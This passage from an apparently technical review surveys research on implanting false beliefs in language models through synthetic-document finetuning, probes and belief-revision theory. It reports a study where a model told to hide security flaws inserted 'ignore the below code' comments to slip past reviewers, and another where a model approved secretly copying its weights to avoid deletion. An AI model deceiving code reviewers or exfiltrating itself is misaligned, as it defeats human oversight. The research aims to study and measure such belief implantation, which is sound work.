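A mistake in the first study showed how much the documents need to agree with one another. Wang and colleagues originally reported that the revision step greatly increased belief. They later found that the model writing the first drafts had never seen the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it and revision had been fixing the contradictions. Once they corrected the error, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues then tested this directly by improving a set of poor documents in one respect at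 a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents matched the universe context more closely or stated the claim more directly. Making them more realistic mattered much less, and replacing invented experts with famous ones made no difference.

### How much of the spread the documents supply

A bare claim leaves many of its consequences open. Slocum and colleagues give the example of the inverse-cube law, which might change the length of the Earth's year unless something else keeps it the same. The question has a definite mathematical form. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius *r* around a star of mass *M*, gravity has to supply exactly the acceleration that keeps the planet on the circle. If *k* is the strength of the inverse-cube force and *v* is the planet's speed, then

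*kM*/*r*³ = *v*²/*r*

This gives *v* = √(*kM*)/*r*, so the planet's year is

*T* = 2π*r*/*v* = 2π*r*²/√(*kM*)

The right choice of *k* keeps the Earth's year at 365 days. But under the false law, a planet's year grows with the square of its distance from the Sun, rather than with the distance to the power 3/2. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last about 27 Earth years (5.2²), but astronomers observe about 12. Anyone who accepts the false law therefore has to reject the observed orbit or the measured distance, or add another force to explain the difference.

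In AGM, the entrenchment ordering determines which of these beliefs to give up, whereas in SDF the person who writes the universe context can make that choice. Thousands of documents then repeat it, so some of the spread that a tester later finds in the model comes directly from the training text.

The training text can also include answers to likely objections. Slocum and colleagues tried training on synthetic conversations as an alternative to documents. In one, an assistant explains why cakes need 450°F, claiming that the heat gives a perfect dark crust, makes the cake rise quickly and evenly, and caramelises the flavours. It cites a real and widely used baking textbook in support. A cook would object that the cake would burn, but the assistant presents the dark crust as an advantage. In the terms of the brain example, this training gives *f* supporting beliefs and weakens the truths that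 would count against it.

Another false claim is that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that reflect the Fibonacci sequence. The universe context supplies an invented discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23 percent. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require courses in neuroscience, the trained model recommended the courses and cited the discoverer, the analysis and the hedge fund. The recommendation may have been the model's own inference, but the training documents were so varied that they could easily have included a course plan it learned from.

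Slocum and colleagues also kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts had produced them. In the least varied set, every document paraphrased the universe context. Variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirectly related tasks. They conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the claim with the rest of its knowledge. A simpler explanation is that more varied documents cover more of the consequences being tested. Removing every document that mentions a particular consequence, and then testing the model on that consequence, would help separate the two explanations.

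### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four classes.

| Class | Example | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. | Nothing in the model's training text |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022. | Reports of a particular event |
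| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law. | Basic science or history |

The classes roughly follow how much an AGM agent would have to give up to accept each claim. An agent with no opinion about Indonesia's application can add the claim without giving anything up, as the vacuity postulate allows, but to accept the inverse-cube law it has to revise a good deal of physics.

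The researchers compared SDF with two other methods, prompting and the weight editor AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model, and the researchers used the most effective one. AlphaEdit replaces one object with another, so they broke each universe context into single-sentence facts and rewrote each fact as such a replacement.

Three tests measured how far each claim spread. In the cake example, the model wrote code for a smart oven or designed a recipe page as a downstream task. To test a causal implication, it advised on temperature safety in commercial kitchens. It also made a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from several guessed quantities, of a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The budget depends on the claim only indirectly, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or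 the truth better, and the scores excluded answers that did not clearly fit either.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | High, except for egregious claims | Low | High, except for egregious claims |
| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | Claim affects the reasoning | Mostly no effect | Claim affects the reasoning |
| Warning that training included a falsehood | Belief falls substantially | Fails | Belief falls slightly |
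| Critique of a text that asserts the claim | Belief often collapses | Fails | Belief survives, except for the least plausible claims |
| Four-turn debate | Model often gives up the claim | Fails | Belief survives for most classes |

Some of the effects spread to distantly related topics. For instance, the gravity model gave different estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

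The judge's standard was fairly loose, however, because an answer can mention a claim without depending on it. One question asked how much tuition revenue universities in the north-eastern United States earn from graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The SDF model cited the Fibonacci claim as a cause of growing demand and estimated about $66 million, based on 68 students per programme. The prompted model also cited the claim, but assumed 20 students per programme and estimated $23 million. The AlphaEdit model ignored the claim and estimated $23.4 million, which suggests that the claim barely affected the prompted model's estimate. One answer from each model isn't enough to tell whether that was typical.

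AlphaEdit often implanted one piece of a story without the rest, and generating more rewrites of each fact didn't reliably help. Its format suits facts like "The capital of France is Paris" much better than a result like "The amendment passed by 52 to 48 percent". The model can't connect a rewrite to the other facts if it leaves out which amendment it means, but if the rewrite adds too much context, AlphaEdit's key represents the whole preceding phrase instead of the subject. The comparison therefore shows that AlphaEdit is poor at implanting narratives, a harder task than the one it was designed for.

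### Argument, reflection and new evidence

Prompting and SDF produced similar results until someone challenged the model. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution, but one of the false claims was that it passed by 52 to 48 percent. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model gave the true result, while the SDF model repeated the false one.

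A model can't use common sense to work out how Kansas voted, though. If its only memory of the vote is false, it has no other premises to work out the truth from, so this kind of robustness is easy to achieve. By contrast, a model that knows some astronomy could in principle recover the law of gravity.

The SDF model did no better when told that a different model with false beliefs had written its earlier answer. Asked to find the error, it suggested that the error might be about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, and never questioned the vote. In the debate, it defended the false result with details from the universe context, such as unexpectedly high turnout in rural counties. Its opponent mostly argued that such a narrow win could not have had such immediate and sweeping effects. This argument is weak because a narrow majority can amend a constitution just as a large one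 can. The opponent never gave the real result in that transcript.

Slocum and colleagues also confronted models with outside facts that contradicted the implanted claim. The models still kept the claim and often replied that the matter needed "a nuanced understanding", a phrase vague enough to let them accept both the claim and the facts. This is the third possible outcome, in which the falsehood and the truth remain side by side.

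New information changed the models' beliefs more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a full description of the true version, belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. But when the search returned the false version, the original model shifted by a comparable amount for most classes, even though it had started with the correct belief. The models seem to defer to detailed documents in their prompt, true or not.

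Longer reasoning had little effect. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They told it to look for contradictions and made it think for longer in four ways, such as asking it to work in 30 steps or to imagine spending a full day on the question. None of these consistently reduced its belief in the claims up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, after which the model only repeated itself. Once it had taken a side, it switched in 10 percent of cases or fewer. In one case it recalled that the common advice for cakes is 350°F, compared that with 450°F, and chose 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training rewards models for reasoning from their beliefs and gives them little practice in questioning those beliefs.

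The SDF models did more than pretend to believe the false claims. Slocum and colleagues instructed an unmodified model to pretend that the claims were true, then tested both kinds of model in situations where the false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model dropped subtle claims, and false events set before its training cutoff, much more often than the SDF model did. They also trained a model on conversations that each opened with an instruction to pretend, and it stopped expressing the belief entirely when they removed the instruction. Their explanation is that a model can learn a falsehood as part of a role without changing what it believes outside that role.

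### What the probes found

Behaviour alone can't rule out that a model internally represents the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to pairs of true and false statements about each implanted claim. They counted a belief as implanted only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Both prompting and SDF passed this test for most claims, but not the most egregious ones.

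Prompting passed the probe test, but the prompted models gave up many of these claims when challenged. The probe results therefore call for caution, since a probe can classify a claim as true even when the model doesn't hold it firmly.

A harder test let the probe learn what implanted falsehoods look like. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The probe identified most of the falsehoods, but with SDF it missed all the false events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it. The claims it missed appear to be stored much like genuine knowledge.

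A probe that detects a falsehood may be responding to something other than the model's disbelief. When the researchers examined what such a probe relied on, they found features associated with hypothetical situations and with how normal something seems. The synthetic documents use words like "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have partly detected this word choice. Wang and colleagues suggest a stricter test that finetunes the model itself to tell its implanted beliefs from its genuine ones and checks whether it still fails.

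### The gravity model: fragmented or unconvinced?

Implausibility is the main limit on SDF. Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions, and this explained close to 60 percent of the variation between claims on most of their measures. Disclaimers in the documents weakened belief in egregious claims but otherwise made little difference. When the researchers cut the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 without changing the amount of training, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80 to 50 percent, while belief in more plausible claims held up.

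In the clearest case, Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on a false inverse-cube law of gravity, and the model used it to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it descriptions of that law and the correct inverse-square law and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the correct one. Slocum and colleagues found that Llama also applied the false law in problems but identified it as false when they asked it to criticise a text.

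The model's beliefs may be fragmented, so that it uses the false law to solve problems and the true law to judge claims. Or it may have a single weak belief in the false law, strong enough that it uses the formula but too weak to survive a direct comparison.

Belief in egregious claims and performance on the side-by-side comparison both kept increasing with the number of documents. This suggests that the documents were gradually strengthening a single weak belief, although they could also have been extending a fragment of belief to new contexts.

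The reasoning results are harder to explain this way. A weak belief should weaken further as a model searches for contradictions, but longer reasoning did not consistently reduce belief even in egregious claims. The few switches for those claims were mostly from false to true. Fragmentation explains the stability, since a model reasoning within one fragment might never reach the facts stored in another. It also predicts the split reasonably well, because the model would draw on the falsehood when using a claim and on the truth when evaluating it.

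The critique test may exaggerate the split, because a model told that a text contains an error will naturally pick the least plausible statement. A useful control would be to give the gravity model a text containing the correct law and ask what is false in it. If it rejected the correct law too, the original result would mostly reflect the instruction to find fault.

Another false claim tested by Wang and colleagues shows an even wider gap between using a claim and believing it. They taught a model that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code", and instructed it to hide security flaws in its programs. The model sometimes added such comments, even though it almost always recognised the claim as false in a direct comparison. Putting the claim in the prompt had the same effect, so a model can act on a claim while barely believing it.

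*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. If so, the gravity model may have no single underlying belief for the tests to find. The two explanations still predict different responses to evidence. A tester could give the model a physics problem that states Jupiter's distance from the Sun and its 12-year orbit, and ask it to explain both. A model with a firm but isolated belief should keep the inverse-cube law and question the measurements or invent another force, while a model with a weak belief should drop the law.

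### One model that accepts whatever its prompt contains

SDF needs a separate training run for each claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, 2026) tried to train a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and wrote documents that treat each one as true. During training, each document followed a prompt containing its fact, so the model learned to write as if the tagged fact were true. They then tested the model on false facts it had never seen.

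The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers in which the model acts on the fact without citing the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about new facts, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Over that range, each tenfold increase in training facts added about 0.1. Adding more documents per fact helped much less. With 40 training facts, going from 100 to 500 documents for each raised the belief rate from 0.28 to 0.32.

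The same generator produced both the training and test facts, which probably made the test easier. On false facts from two public datasets, one of them RippleEdits, the belief rate was about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000. A larger, 27-billion-parameter model acted on new facts about 90 percent of the time, but its belief rate never exceeded 0.2 because it usually cited the prompt.

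This method tests inference better than ordinary SDF does, because no document spells out the consequences of a new fact. For most classes, the model still used the tagged fact in causal questions and Fermi estimates nearly as often as a model trained with SDF on that fact alone. In some answers, true beliefs changed to fit the tagged fact. In one example, the tagged fact was that Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in Seattle in 1978. When the user mentioned records of a Microsoft office in Albuquerque in 1975, a Llama model trained in the same way replied that Albuquerque was only an early place of operations. It also moved the founders' first famous program, a version of BASIC for the Altair computer, from 1975 to 1978.

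Another model was taught that the Titanic sank near Hawaii in 1925. It kept roughly the right launch date and filled the years before the sinking by inventing a reconstruction in 1920 and a Pacific route that opened in 1923. Sutradhar and Roger drew these examples from answers already classified as showing belief in the false claims, so the examples illustrate how the spread can look but give little evidence of how often it happens.

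The beliefs held up less well under challenge than those taught by ordinary SDF. In one test, the questions assumed the true version, so the model had to contradict the user to keep the tagged fact. In another, the user asked whether the model was sure and then insisted that authoritative sources disagreed. The method also did poorly on events after the knowledge cutoff, although these are the easiest claims to teach with ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger think this is because the model knows nothing else about such events and so attributes them to the prompt.

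Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the tagged fact and never mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate to the level of ordinary SDF on some tests. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, and they warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. The training also covered the model's written reasoning, so that reasoning can't be used to tell whether belief increased.

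As a partial check, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms came up often when the original model dealt with a false tagged fact. In the trained models, both before and after reinforcement learning, they came up no more often for false tagged facts than for true ones. This is evidence against the idea that the models privately reject what they assert. However, a model that had learned to follow the tag without considering whether its contents were true might give the same result.

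## Effects on neighbouring and unrelated beliefs

SDF can make a model rely on a false claim in tasks that never mention it. Most of the tests so far asked about the claim or its consequences, so they could easily have missed changes elsewhere. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a small study of two Llama 3 models, also checked unrelated beliefs.

### Reading beliefs with a probe

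The experimenter finetuned two models, one with 3 billion parameters (3B) and one with 8 billion (8B), on one false claim at a time. The cake claim was bad baking advice, such as using frozen butter in the batter (40,000 documents). The planet claim was that astronomers discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024 (60,000 documents). The maths claim was that the result of a calculation depends on where in the world someone does it (80,000 documents).

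Each claim came with 20 downstream statements that it makes more likely but doesn't prove, their negations, and 20 unrelated statements. For the claim about the planet, one downstream statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, and one unrelated statement was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. Another 40 statements were plainly true or plainly false, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*.

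The probe was a very simple one. It takes the average activations for true statements, μ_T, and for false statements, μ_F, and uses the difference between them as a direction:

*w* = μ_T − μ_F

For a new statement with activations *a*, the probe's reading is σ(*w* · *a*), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The experimenter built the probe from statements about Spanish vocabulary, and in the 8B model it classified statements on other topics with an average accuracy of 93.5 percent.

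These readings are only a rough substitute for credences. Before any finetuning, the probe gave 0.94 for the invented planet and 0.68 for the maths claim in the 3B model. The model is unlikely to have believed that arithmetic varies from place to place, so the probe was probably responding partly to something other than truth. Changes in the readings are therefore more informative than their absolute values.

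### Which neighbouring beliefs moved

A coherent reasoner that becomes more confident in a statement becomes less confident in its negation by the same amount. If training instead pushes every reading up or down together, a statement and its negation move in the same direction. With *d* for the average change in the downstream statements and *n* for the change in their negations, the two effects come apart:

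spread = (*d* − *n*)/2

drift = (*d* + *n*)/2

The last two columns below apply these formulas to the published changes.

| Claim and model | Target | Downstream (*d*) | Negations (*n*) | Spread | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake, 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 | +0.165 | +0.105 |
| Cake, 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.015 | −0.035 |
| Planet, 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| Planet, 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.015 | −0.045 |
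| Maths, 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 | +0.160 | −0.060 |
| Maths, 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 | +0.210 | −0.050 |

The contrast is sharpest for the cake claim. The target rose in both models, but the downstream statements rose by 0.27 in the 3B model and fell by 0.02 in the 8B model. That small fall looks like part of a general drift, which was slightly negative in the 8B model for all three claims. The planet claim is not very informative, because its target started so high that it could hardly rise.

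The experimenter suggests that larger models make more specific changes, and the 3B model did disturb the unrelated statements more. But the maths claim spread at least as far in the 8B model as in the 3B model, so size can't be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that the 8B model never quite accepted the cake claim. Its reading for that claim rose from 0.09 to only 0.47, while the 3B model's reached 0.80, and the maths claim ended at about 0.9 in both models. In AGM, a sentence that the agent doesn't accept adds nothing to its other beliefs. A Bayesian reasoner would instead adjust its belief in the consequences in proportion to the rise, so if the 8B model had connected the cake claim to its consequences as strongly as the 3B model did, the spread should have been about 0.12.

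### A narrower gap between truths and falsehoods

The plain truths and falsehoods are unrelated to baking, planets or geography, so any change in their readings is a side effect. The average readings for the 8B model are below. The gaps are as published, and some differ by 0.01 from the subtracted readings because of rounding.

| Training text | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
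| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Cake claim | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Planet claim | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Maths claim | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary assistant conversations | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Maths problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The gap also narrowed in the 3B model, from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79, but mainly because readings for falsehoods rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. Readings for truths hardly changed. Refitting the probe after finetuning did not remove the effect.

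The readings became less extreme, but the model did not necessarily make more mistakes. Averages of 0.70 and 0.03 are still far apart, and a cutoff between them might sort nearly every statement correctly. A longer version of *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* therefore overstates the change when it describes it as damage to the model's general ability to track the truth.

The experimenter also concludes that falsehood specifically narrows the gap, because the travel dialogues and assistant conversations left it unchanged. The maths problems seriously weaken this conclusion, because they were not false yet reduced the gap to 0.75, further than the cake claim did. The experimenter attributes this to a change of domain, but the false documents also differed from the two harmless controls in format and subject. The controls were conversations, while the false documents were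 synthetic texts, such as articles and recipes, about a single subject. The experiment lacked a control set of synthetic documents about a true claim, written in the same way and in the same quantity.

The amount of text might also matter. In the 8B model, the gap shrank steadily as the number of documents rose from 40,000 to 80,000. But the 3B model showed no such pattern, and 80,000 travel dialogues did no harm.

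False content still has some effect when the training sets are matched more closely. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on different sets of answers to 100 questions about food safety. One set was accurate but written in the voice of a wellness magazine, and another was false. They tested how well each model pushed back against users with dangerous delusions. The original model scored 0.74, the model trained on accurate answers in the wellness voice scored 0.58, and the model trained on false answers scored 0.10. Tone alone therefore lowered the score somewhat, and false content apparently lowered it much more. But false advice about food safety is also dangerous, so the model may have learned to disregard harm rather than truth.

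*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used true and false versions of 12 recent events for which the model already strongly favoured the true outcome. Training on the false versions made models misaligned, meaning they behaved badly in ways their developers would not want. The paper points out that a model can't tell a falsehood from a genuine update that contradicts what it knows. If so, the harm may come from the contradiction, which in AGM terms forces the model to give up old beliefs. A true but surprising claim would then do as much harm as a false one. Contradiction still wouldn't explain the maths problems, which presumably contradicted very little.

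### Why the most extreme beliefs moved most

In the probe study, readings for downstream statements rose most when they started low, and readings for negations fell most when they started high. The rank correlation between the starting reading and the change averaged −0.67 for downstream statements and −0.39 for negations. The experimenter concludes that strong prior confidence doesn't protect a belief. This seems to contradict the idea of entrenchment, according to which the firmest beliefs should move least.

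Part of the pattern could be regression to the mean. A statement with an unusually high reading may owe some of it to a quirk of wording that happens to line up with the probe. If finetuning disturbs those quirks, the next reading will tend to be closer to average, even if the model's belief is the same. Suppose the readings before and after training are equally spread out and have a correlation of *r*. The correlation between the starting reading and the change is then

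−√((1 − *r*)/2)

When *r* is 0.7, this gives −0.39, which matches the figure for negations. To get the downstream figure of −0.67, *r* would have to be about 0.1, meaning the first and second readings would be almost unrelated. The downstream result is therefore harder to dismiss as noise, unless finetuning also moved the readings closer together, which would make the correlation more negative.

The unrelated statements showed no systematic trend. This also counts against a purely statistical explanation, because regression to the mean should affect them too. With 20 statements per set in each of six experiments, chance is unlikely to produce −0.67, but a weak trend among the unrelated statements could easily be missed. Measuring the same statements in two models finetuned on different harmless texts would show how much movement to expect when neither is trained on a false claim.

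One of the study's plots uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which makes changes in probability near 0 or 1 look larger than equal changes near 0.5. On this scale, a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 counts as 1.65 and a rise from 0.50 to 0.54 as only 0.16, although both are changes of 0.04 in probability.

Even if the trend is real, it is weak evidence about entrenchment. A downstream statement that starts low and rises is moving in the direction the new claim supports, so the experiment never created the kind of conflict that would test entrenchment. The model also had little reason to be sure about things like school curricula in 2025, so an extreme reading there may have reflected unsupported confidence. Very extreme readings barely moved when the belief had better support. In the 8B model, plain falsehoods started at an average of 0.02 and ended at 0.03 or 0.04.

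### Real things and invented ones

Another kind of collateral change appears when a model has to say whether something exists. Sutradhar and Roger used a measure that Nutter and colleagues introduced in 2026. It asks the model whether a thing is real or fictional, starts the answer with "It is", and compares the probabilities of the next word:

*p* = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The test pairs 24 invented names with real things of the same type, such as the made-up mineral orrenite with olivine. The score is the difference between the averages for the real things and the invented names, taken over several wordings and system prompts. A model that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1, and one that can't separate them at all scores 0. The SDF column below averages 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false claim. The last column shows the one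 model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to believe whatever claim appears inside a tag.

| Average *p* | Original | SDF on one claim | Tag-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real things | 0.946 | 0.963 | 0.958 |
| Invented things | 0.008 | 0.343 | 0.116 |
| Difference | 0.938 | 0.620 | 0.842 |

The SDF models became much more credulous about unfamiliar names but did not start doubting real things. They remained good at recognising famous fiction such as Hogwarts, where the difference fell only from 0.992 to 0.925. One false claim does not imply that orrenite exists, so the models may have learned more generally that unfamiliar things are usually real, because confident documents kept presenting them as real. Training on obscure but true facts would show whether the effect comes from falsehood or just novelty.

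The tag-trained model learned from documents about more than a thousand false claims, yet it kept more of its sense of reality than models trained on a single false claim. Each of its documents followed a tag stating the claim, and its training also included true claims and ordinary questions with the original model's answers. How the training presents falsehoods may therefore matter more than how many there are.

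Sutradhar and Roger found no loss on three standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, so such benchmarks can miss this kind of change. Højmark and Scheurer did find some loss on general benchmarks after SDF. Some of their models also finished an answer and then continued with random text, in 2 to 10 percent of responses from one large model and almost never in another. Højmark and Scheurer suspect that the synthetic documents, which lack chat formatting, make a model unlearn when to stop.

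According to their notes, the document generator also overused the name "Sarah Chen", which appeared 439,000 times in their data. A model trained on such text could easily learn something about the name that has nothing to do with the intended claim.

### How far the changes reach

Højmark and Scheurer more often saw too little spread than too much. Their models could recall a claim when asked but often ignored it during a task, and rewriting the documents to resemble the task helped. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports similarly limited spread. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed how models talked about those subjects, but not how they answered loosely related questions or behaved on other tasks.

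Training on conversations in which the speaker stated liberal or conservative views had broader effects. The ideological shift was weaker on questions further in meaning from the training text, but it still affected results on a test of gender bias. One interpretation is that a stated opinion shows the model what sort of speaker to imitate, while a document about farming mostly provides information about farming.

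Semantic distance is a poor substitute for logical distance, though. "The timetable is current" and "the timetable is not current" are close in meaning, but a model that becomes surer of one should become less sure of the other. Simple association should produce a shift that fades with semantic distance. Logical spread should instead affect statements that depend on the claim, however distant, and leave close but independent ones unchanged.

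Training can also change unrelated answers without moving the model's weights very far. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a lower limit on this spillover for models finetuned on a few examples with a squared-error objective. Up to factors that depend on the model, the average squared change elsewhere is at least

γ² × (average squared change on the training examples)

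Training has to move the weights in particular directions to fit the new examples, and γ measures how sensitive the model's other outputs are to those directions. If all of those outputs are sensitive, some spillover is unavoidable, however small the step. In experiments on simple models, this sensitivity predicted spillover, but the distance between inputs did not. The result fits the earlier evidence on gradient similarity in edited models. However, the guarantee weakens as the number of training examples grows, so it provides little direct evidence about SDF with 40,000 documents.

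The two kinds of change are easy to confuse in a test of behaviour. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* used SDF to teach Qwen3-32B that a research consortium had concluded in 2027 that some advanced language models are moral persons. The consortium's finding covered only certain other models, but when an automated auditor interviewed Qwen3-32B about AI welfare, it called itself a moral person and approved of secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. In five more practical scenarios, it behaved much like the original model.

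In another scenario, the model came across documents about the mistreatment of AI systems and received very bad scores. The transcripts showed that the model had mostly been making up calls to software tools, which is a general fault. Anyone who read only the scores could have mistaken this for an effect of the new belief.

### Separating logical spread from collateral change

Training two copies of a model on opposite claims helps separate spread from drift, because changes that both copies share can't come from what either claim says. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal American teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved far from the original model's political views, but they usually ended up close to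 each other. The formulas for spread and drift also apply here, with *d* and *n* as the changes in the two copies, and by that measure most of Terry's effect was drift.

Graham and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained some models on right-leaning answers about economics and others on left-leaning ones. The models mostly moved in opposite directions on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and hardly at all on whether jigsaw puzzles are relasing. The content of the training answers therefore mattered. But a view about taxes doesn't imply a view about prison sentences, even though the two tend to go together in people, so the change still counts as collateral. Training models on opposite answers can show which changes depend on content, but not which of those changes follow logically from the answers.

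An experimenter could measure logical spread by controlling which beliefs the false claim is logically connected to. Suppose one group of models first learns that an invented prize, the Harlow Medal, goes to anyone who discovers a dwarf planet, and a second group learns that it goes to anyone who discovers a comet. Both groups then train on the same documents, which claim that the dwarf planet MakeMake II was discovered in 2024 but never mention the medal. When asked whether anyone earned the medal in 2024, only the first group can infer from this claim that someone did. General credulity, a change of style or damage to the model should affect both groups about equally because they train on the same documents, so the difference between their answers measures logical spread. Repeating the test with a claim about a comet would check that the medal's wording wasn't responsible for the difference.

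The same design can test whether the falsehood displaces beliefs that conflict with it. Before training on the planet documents, one group of models could be taught that a certain catalogue lists every known dwarf planet and has no entry for MakeMake II, while another is taught that the catalogue lists every known comet. The first group can't consistently keep both beliefs about the catalogue once it accepts the planet. The experimenter could then measure whether these models stop affirming that the catalogue is complete, start affirming that it has an entry for MakeMake II, reject the planet, or continue to affirm everything. Repeating the measurement after consistency training would show whether that training spreads the falsehood to logically connected beliefs, removes it, or merely causes more collateral change.

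## What later training does to a false belief

A model usually continues to learn after it has learned a false claim. Developers may later train it to deny the claim, or train it on something unrelated. What the model believes at that point only partly determines whether it regains the true beliefs that the false claim displaced.

### Why a second revision needs an ordering

AGM covers only a single revision. The entrenchment ordering determines which beliefs survive, but AGM produces only a new belief set, not a new ordering to guide the next revision. Huber continues the story of Sophia, who heard a forecast of rain for Tuesday and Wednesday and gave up her belief that Wednesday would be sunny. Tuesday then turns out to be sunny. Perhaps Sophia misheard the forecast, or forecasts are not always reliable. AGM gives her no way to choose between these explanations, because it didn't update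 her ordering after the first revision.

Two agents with the same beliefs but different orderings can therefore react differently to the same information. The ordering can also change while the beliefs stay the same. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, imagine an agent who believes *p*, believes *q* more firmly, and then learns that at least one is false. The agent would normally keep *q*, but may keep *p* instead if somebody has just confirmed *p*. In the brain example, telling a model again that scans are accurate might change none of its answers but still determine whether that belief survives when training later adds the ten percent claim.

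### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued that the AGM postulates are too weak to rule out improper responses to a series of observations, and they added four more. These are the best-known rules for repeated revision. Here *K* stands for the agent's beliefs together with their ordering, and the equations compare the resulting beliefs.

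| Postulate | Statement | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If *q* implies *p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* = *K* ∗ *q* | Learning *p* first makes no difference if the agent then learns something more specific. |
| 2 | If *q* implies ¬*p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* = *K* ∗ *q* | Learning *p* first makes no difference if the agent then learns something that rules *p* out. |
| 3 | If *K* ∗ *q* contains *p*, so does (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* | If *q* alone would lead the agent to believe *p*, it still does after the agent has learned *p*. |
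| 4 | If *K* ∗ *q* does not contain ¬*p*, neither does (*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* | If *q* alone would not make the agent reject *p*, it still doesn't after the agent has learned *p*. |

In terms of possible worlds, revising by *p* preserves the plausibility order among the worlds where *p* is true and among the worlds where *p* is false. Worlds where *p* is true can become more plausible relative to worlds where *p* is false, but never less.

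The second postulate has a striking consequence for a false claim *f*. Put *f* for *p* and ¬*f* for *q*:

(*K* ∗ *f*) ∗ ¬*f* = *K* ∗ ¬*f*

If the agent disbelieved *f* at the start, ¬*f* was already in *K*, and revising by a sentence that the agent already believes leaves its beliefs as they were. So *K* ∗ ¬*f* = *K*, and therefore

(*K* ∗ *f*) ∗ ¬*f* = *K*

All the original beliefs return, including every truth that *f* displaced. The correction doesn't have to mention *f*. "Accurate scans show activity throughout the brain" would work equally well if the agent originally believed it, because it implies that the ten percent claim is false.

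Merely withdrawing *f* does not have this effect. The Harper identity, which defines giving up a belief in terms of revision, gives

(*K* ∗ *f*) ÷ *f* = (*K* ∗ *f*) ∩ ((*K* ∗ *f*) ∗ ¬*f*) = (*K* ∗ *f*) ∩ *K*

The agent keeps only what it believed both before it learned *f* and while it held *f*. It didn't believe a displaced truth while it held *f*, so that truth stays lost, as does the denial of *f*. Chopra, Ghose and Meyer note in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* that requiring the denial to return would contradict the basic postulates, because contraction can only remove beliefs.

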